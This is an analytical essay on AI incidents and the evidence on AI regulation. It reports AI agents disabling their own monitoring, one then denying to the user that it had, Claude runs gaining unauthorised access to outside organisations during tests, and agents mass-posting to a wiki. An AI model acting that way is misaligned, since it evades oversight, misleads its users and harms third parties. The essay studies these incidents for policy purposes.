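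OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government is now planning AI safety laws. The nearly three months without a warning could have been far more serious if the agent had left a way back in or taken sensitive data.

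Misbehaviour continued after OpenAI tightened its controls. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic security alerts. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, so that the program would match a reference version, and then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI thinks this may be harmless persistence with a task, but says it has no satisfying explanation. But it published these cases within weeks, and faster discovery improves safety even if it makes the record look worse.

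Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. These involved six runs and unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

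Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is the nearest thing to a published incident rate, but it is already out of date. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident. The rate also comes from hacking tests that Anthropic ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it can't be applied to ordinary uses of Claude, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

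Carelessness partly caused the first three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside firm's test environment was set up wrongly and let the models onto the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A correctly configured test would have prevented those three incidents but not this one.

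Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of the riskiest training was still on hold at the start of September.

Most of these agent incidents happened during training or testing, often with safeguards reduced, so they are weak evidence about how safely released products behave. But they affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test. A law that applied only when a company released a model would have missed most of them.

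### Harm to users and children

Agent break-ins have so far done little direct harm to individuals. Chatbots may have done more, because so many people confide in them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

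The figure counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got useful help. OpenAI also announced that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. This is the kind of progress supporters of research think of first, and with so many people in distress, even a small improvement could matter a great deal. But nobody has published a comparison of what happened to users before and after the update, so its effect on suicides is unknown.

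Available counts of incidents involving AI-generated images and video are rising steeply. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, reported that it identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of a rise this large. Video generators also became much more capable over the same period. Better refusals in commercial products do little to stop people who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, so the number of these videos can rise even while the leading companies' models become safer.

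### A controlled trial of misuse

An incident report can show that a criminal used AI, but not whether the criminal would have failed without it. A randomised trial can give better evidence of the difference AI makes. Hong and colleagues ran one with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

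This is good evidence against assuming that a model can turn any beginner into a competent laboratory worker just because it answers hard biology questions. Practical skill still mattered, so a jailbreak that extracts biological advice does not automatically make someone a capable attacker.

The trial can't rule out a modest effect. With 153 people split evenly between two groups, and a task that half of novices can do without AI, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points either way. The result also applies only to novices, who may gain less from advice than people with laboratory experience, and to models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about whether today's models need stronger safeguards. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show when the result changed, and governments could easily fund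 this kind of safety research.

### Why incident counts can mislead

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, is the best-known public count. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The number of users and the attention of journalists were also growing, so the increase does not show that AI became more dangerous to use.

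Suppose a company's agents carry out 1 million tasks in a year, with 100 harmful incidents per million. Researchers then cut the rate tenfold, while use grows fiftyfold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 with the fix | Year 2 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Incidents | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

The research prevented 4,500 incidents, yet the public suffered five times as many incidents as the year before. The incident rate is a better measure than the total of whether the research worked, but a worse measure of whether society needs further protection.

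Outsiders see neither number, and they can't tell a tenfold improvement from no improvement by counting press reports. If the press reported 2% of incidents in the first year and 10% in the second, the count would rise from 2 to 50 even with the fix. The count would also reach 50 without the fix if the press had reported 1% of the 5,000 incidents.

The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches for them. In September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. A month later its list had 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The list grew because OpenAI had searched its old records and disclosed more, not because its agents had become three times as dangerous. Companies that search less thoroughly, or publish nothing, can look safer than OpenAI and Anthropic without being safer. METR has documented dozens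 more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Companies also decide which incidents are worth disclosing. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the episode, admitted it had not disclosed it and promised a disclosure framework. Compulsory reporting might not have brought the episode to light either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European Union's code covers serious harm and security breaches, and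 that reports go to authorities instead of the public. The posts did no obvious harm, but they were a sign that agents could communicate in ways nobody had approved.

News-based monitors have a different weakness in that they mix actual harm with possible harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to label news stories as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where harm is plausible. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies a company's warning about its future models as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) covers a staff reorganisation, on the grounds that it could make future harm more likely. Such entries can help people watching for danger, but a total that adds them to break-ins and deaths has no clear meaning.

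A useful measure would be the number of incidents per million tasks, broken down by severity and kind of work. Companies would have to search for incidents the same way every year, or publish how much better their searches had become. They could estimate what they miss by hiding known examples of misbehaviour in the records and counting how many their monitors find. If a monitor found 80 of 100 such examples, 400 detected incidents would suggest about 500 in total, provided the real ones were as easy to spot. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. With such logs, both sides of the dispute could compare the failure rate in real use with the laboratory results.

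## What AI rules and company pledges have changed so far

Governments have tried bans, disclosure laws, export controls and voluntary agreements on AI, and some of these changed what companies did within weeks. It is much harder to tell whether they reduced harm, because that requires a comparison with people or companies the rule didn't affect, and hardly anyone has made one. The main controlled study of a restriction on AI measured how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected programmers' output, not harm.

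### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing large amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded by telling users more about how it used their data, letting them object to its use in training, and asking Italians to confirm their age. The authority lifted the ban in late April. The ban had changed OpenAI's conduct in about four weeks, though nobody has measured whether Italians' privacy improved.

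Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the ban with four working days after it:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the other three countries

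The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall, but slightly less on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the less experienced programmers had been losing time on answers whose faults they couldn't recognise.

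The result is fragile. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasized a drop in software releases during the first two working days after the ban. The ban also did not block all AI use. GitHub's own AI coding tool still worked, and tentative evidence suggests that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

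This study is weak evidence for or against a slowdown. The ban stopped people in one country from using a finished product, while OpenAI went on developing the next one. The study also covers only four days of work with a 2023 chatbot that made far more coding mistakes than today's models.

### Sexualised images and chatbots for children

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from editing photographs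 of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The number of images posted publicly fell, but the chatbot itself didn't reliably change. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In a second round later that month, it did so for 29 of 43, a fall from 82% to 67% that could be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request, so the remedy was already in use elsewhere. Regulators got Grok's developer to adopt part of it without any rule on how fast AI may develop. Nobody has published a count of victims before and after the announcement.

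Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, followed a similar course. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI. OpenAI added parental controls the next month. Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations from late November 2025, a major restriction for a company with so many young users.

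California's law on companion chatbots took effect only in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Since the biggest changes came before the law, lawsuits and bad publicity probably did more to bring them about. (Legislators were already debating the bill, which may have helped.)

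No study shows whether fewer children have harmed themselves as a result. Such a study would be difficult because Character.AI barred minors everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected group of its young users for comparison. Some of those users may have moved to chatbots with fewer safeguards. From July 2027, operators must report to California how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rise in referrals could mean better detection or more distress.

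### What California's disclosure law has disclosed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the closest thing to a test of modest regulation of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

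The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. Companies must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

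Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, which is also why Amodei used to favour disclosure rules. If that is its purpose, the law should be judged by what the state has learned from it.

It learned little from the law about the most serious incident so far. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident:

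| Incident that a developer must report | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

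Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the last of these in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so that condition was arguably met. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, and it was even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company would often have to investigate an incident before it knew whether it had to report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, because the reports are supposed to provide the information.

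Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary, and the public might not have seen it. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies have filed many reports or none. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

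SB 53 may have more effect by making companies' own promises enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this release lacked them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". Such a law lets outsiders hold a company to its written commitments, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full rules.

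Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have done better. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. Both claims are plausible, but neither can be tested. An auditor who visited once a year might easily have missed that OpenAI had left its monitors off during one test.

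Nobody has published an outcome study of SB 53. Too few companies are near the law's $500 million threshold to compare developers just above it with those just below it. Comparing California with other states wouldn't work either, because companies offer the same models in all of them. There is no sign that the law slowed development. Ziosi and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after it passed.

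SB 53's clearest effect so far has been on later laws. New York and Illinois have passed similar ones, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The failure over Hugging Face then helped persuade California to go further. In November 2026 an expert report for Newsom recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. The report also proposes wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Unlike SB 53, a law with that cap would be meant to slow AI.

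OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, also asked for a tougher version after the attack. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules could help protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the summer's incidents, including those at Anthropic and Meta, had triggered the law.

Older consumer protection and privacy laws may prove more useful here than the new ones, because they don't depend on a definition of a frontier model or of deception. California's attorney general is investigating the attack, and a coalition of state attorneys general has told OpenAI that it may have broken those older laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

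### The European Union's late start

The EU AI Act requires more than SB 53 does. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Most of the leading companies signed a code of practice that describes how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

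The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking these duties until August 2026, so any record of enforcement is only months old. Much of the rest of the Act has been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained that the technical standards they were supposed to follow didn't exist yet. Such a delay spares companies pointless work, but it also means nobody can learn from the rules in the meantime.

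No outcome study shows whether the EU's duties for general-purpose models have reduced harm. Companies usually train one model for the whole world, so a safety test required in Europe may benefit Americans just as much, and comparing the two continents could find no effect even if the law worked. Access to models differs more visibly. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. This delayed Europeans' access to the product but didn't stop Meta's research.

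European reports could eventually fill some of the gaps in American ones. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

An administration that opposes slowing AI has taken the strongest action of any government against a frontier model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models before release. According to Lawfare, a planned signing ceremony was called off hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks and others. Critics objected that the review would slow American developers in the race with China. The version Trump signed gave the government at most 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90.

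On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls in this way. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 for hacking tasks such as finding software flaws. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

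Anthropic had new safeguards ready within weeks. MeriTalk reports that the company added classifiers to block harmful cybersecurity requests, although this meant temporarily passing some routine coding tasks to an older model. According to Anthropic, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

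The order changed the company's conduct, but its effect on harm is unknown. Nobody has published an estimate of the attacks it prevented, and anyone planning one could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model, since those stayed available. The order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from organisations that defend power grids and other critical infrastructure, so it may have hindered defenders as well as attackers.

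There is little sign that the order slowed development. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and some were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned, but the order didn't stop Anthropic from training other models, and the company released Claude Opus 5 later in July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. It also described how OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. If every new model were restricted in this way, companies would earn less from each one and might eventually build the next more slowly, but one summer is too short to tell.

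Even people who want governments to be able to block dangerous models criticized how the government intervened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the complaint that the government had created an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", and the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for restricting the military's use of Claude. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that export-control law fits the case. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

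Secrecy about requirements matters for safety as well as fairness. A developer can hire people to make its model resist a certain kind of attack for a certain number of hours if it knows that is the requirement. When it knows only that officials may object, it has more reason to spend its money on lobbying.

### How well companies keep their pledges

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept these commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point for each item if its own public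 documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well may not want to describe how, and most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything. Some companies that scored zero on security, such as Adobe, aren't known for frontier models. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't show that it did anything because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague, treated very different companies alike and included no way to check compliance.

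Companies have kept their pledges least well when doing so required scarce resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this research had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team and later moved to Anthropic, said when he left OpenAI that the team had been struggling for computing power. Because OpenAI broke a promise to support safety research, this case is a problem for people who favor research over regulation and expect companies to do most of that research voluntarily.

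In 2023 Anthropic made its best-known pledge, to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It removed that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. The company was open about the change and kept other commitments, including regular reports on risk. But supporters of regulation cite the same competitive pressure, and it would apply to almost any burdensome pledge that one company makes alone.

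OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026, though neither had promised to. The pauses are poor evidence of how long a company would hold back if its rivals were catching up, because both followed public embarrassment and the two main rivals were in trouble at the same time.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Newer voluntary measures avoid some of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says the four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though it can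 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This is a real improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI let researchers in only afterwards, and for only six days. Evaluators who are already inside a company can notice a problem before it becomes an incident. It is too early to say whether they have prevented any harm. If they write a report that the company doesn't welcome, the evidence to look for is what they found, how long the report took to be released and whether the company changed its plans. A year without such a report could mean that the company is safe or that the evaluators saw too little.

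The White House Accord covers more companies. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulating the industry. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and companies agreed on dates for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

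By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also have January deadlines for internal control standards and board reviews. They face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

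These promises have dates, so they are easier to check than those of 2023. In January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditor may see, whom it reports to and what happens if it objects. Most of the six companies can easily meet the first deadline, and Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outsiders. The accord will face its first hard test when an auditor wants to delay a valuable model.

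### Paperwork and the demand for safety research

Opponents of regulation often argue that it diverts safety staff from research to paperwork. Supporters answer that it makes companies pay for safety work they would otherwise skip. Both could be true, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two effects, such as the hours safety researchers spend on compliance before and after a new law.

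The available estimates of compliance costs are for AI systems other than frontier models. In 2021, before the law existed, the European Commission forecast that its rules would add €6,000–7,000 to the price of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking that it complied, or 5–9% in total. We can infer little from this about the costs to a frontier developer, for which such sums are trivial.

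Such a developer is more likely to run short of people. If its reports kept five safety researchers busy full time, that would be an eighth of Anthropic's 40 technical safety staff or a third of OpenAI's 15, according to the rough 2025 count of the field. Lawyers could do some of the writing, but losing that research time could seriously hurt a small team, especially if the work fell to senior researchers.

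SB 53 probably comes nowhere near this. It requires a framework, occasional short reports and summaries of assessments that careful companies make anyway. Some of what people call paperwork is also useful. If OpenAI had been required to record which monitors were running during its hacking tests, someone might have noticed that none of the usual ones were.

Badly designed reporting rules can do more harm than the amount of paperwork. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only what their risk assessments find, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, companies benefit from assessing less. They favour minimum requirements and regular reports that aren't tied to model releases, because release deadlines encourage companies to rush their tests.

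The evidence that rules create demand is a little more concrete. The export-control order led directly to new classifiers, though these fixed one product under pressure and were not research that other companies could use. California has also passed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI models, and a register of AI auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators evidently expected the rule to create more work than existing auditors could do.

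Because of that shortage, new demand for auditors could pull people away from safety research, as opponents fear. Six companies now need outside auditors within the same month, and METR is already working inside two of them. Training a new auditor takes years, so at first many auditors will be people who would otherwise have been studying how to make models safer. Governments could reduce this conflict by paying to train auditors before audits become compulsory, and both sides of the dispute could support that spending.

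## Evidence from cars, drugs, nuclear power and biology

AI laws are too recent for anyone to have counted the deaths they prevented or caused. Governments have regulated cars, medicines, reactors and laboratory research for much longer, and researchers in several of these fields have estimated how much harm a rule prevented or caused. These cases also make it easier to distinguish inventing a fix from getting everyone to use it.

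### Safety equipment in cars

Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate per mile among Americans in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Better roads, better emergency medicine and a smaller share of young drivers all contributed. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US road safety agency, estimated how much the vehicles themselves contributed. It started from records of fatal crashes and worked backwards, hypothetically removing one piece of safety equipment at a time.

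Kahane estimates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives, 27,621 of them in 2012. He added up calculations for every year, using earlier studies that compared vehicles built just before and just after each device appeared. For example, if 381 drivers died in frontal collisions despite having seat belts on, air bags, and impact-absorbing steering columns, the studies imply that 510 would have died without air bags, 879 without air bags or belts, and 1,000 without any of the three. Safety equipment cut the risk of death by 56%, and everything else together cut it by 57%.

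| Equipment | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | In use by | Federal requirement for new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 1956 | 1968 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 1966 | 1968 |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 1970s | 1998 model year |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 1962 | 1968 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1998 | 2012 model year |

Manufacturers had put all of these devices on sale before the federal government required them. The standards mostly brought existing devices to people who would not have chosen them or could not have afforded them. Of the 385,408 car occupants saved, equipment that met a standard already in force saved 340,451 (88%). This is an upper limit on what the standards achieved, because manufacturers would have fitted some of the equipment anyway. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, had saved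 about 4,800 people before 2012, the first year every new vehicle had it. Manufacturers had known since 2007 that the rule was coming, so some of these people may also have been saved because of it.

The fastest gain came from making people use equipment that had been in their cars for years. Between 1984 and 1988, many states began to require drivers to wear seat belts, and the number of lives that belts saved each year rose from 1,151 to 5,971. Likewise, OpenAI had useful monitors before the attack on Hugging Face but left them off.

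### Whether drivers cancel the gain

Kahane's total assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman had already disputed this in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the safety rules of the 1960s. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking an assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The actual rate showed no benefit compared with that estimate. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit to those inside.

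Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. These studies relied on totals for large populations, in which riskier driving is hard to separate from changes in the economy or in drivers' ages. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used data on individual drivers and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the added safety to travel faster.

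Kahane's figures are consistent with riskier driving offsetting part of the benefit of safer cars. From 1983 to 2012, better equipment halved the risk of death, while everything else reduced it by only about 16%, even though drunk driving fell and emergency care improved. Kahane cites growing numbers of older drivers and longer, faster suburban journeys as reasons for the small reduction, and more reckless driving could be another. But to cancel the whole benefit of the equipment, drivers would have had to become twice as dangerous per mile in 29 years, which is hard to believe.

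Racing drivers may be a better comparison for AI companies than commuters are, because racing drivers are rewarded for using added safety to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The sport later became much safer, and no driver had a fatal crash at a Grand Prix between Ayrton Senna's in 1994 and Jules Bianchi's in 2014. In those years the organisers strengthened the cars but also slowed them down, for instance by requiring smaller engines in 1995. The record doesn't show how much each measure contributed, but it is consistent with the theory that safety research does more good when something also slows the competitors.

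### Medicines that arrive late

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but the scandal helped Congress pass a stricter one. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the 180-day limit.

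Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of genuinely new drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To test whether the 1962 drug law caused the fall, he built a model of drug introductions from earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Sales data and expert opinion suggested that patients had wasted little on useless drugs before the law, so they lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

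The model was based on only 15 years of data, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. A comparison with Britain helps address that possibility, since British companies had access to the same science. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. So the law probably reduced innovation a lot, though somewhat less than the model implies. Peltzman thinks the comparison understates the effect, because British companies also developed drugs with American sales in mind.

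It is less certain that patients were worse off. The study leaves out drug safety, and Peltzman may have overrated the older drugs. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962 and found more than 1,000 ineffective for their claimed uses. Although the law reduced the supply of new drugs, its requirement for proof created demand for well-designed clinical trials, which improved what doctors knew about the new drugs.

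In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Reviews became faster, but the standards for approval stayed the same. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000–310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life. Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster access at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

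The dispute is mainly about the estimate of harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that it had caused 88,000–140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If just 10,000 of those patients each lost ten years of life, the loss from this one drug would be 100,000 years, well above the supposed upper limit. Faster review didn't necessarily cause that loss, because a slower review might also have missed the danger.

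Delay was harmful during the Covid-19 pandemic, when thousands of people were dying every day. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that people waiting for approved treatments often turn to unapproved ones, which may be unsafe or useless, so studies of delay should count that harm too.

### The power stations that replaced reactors

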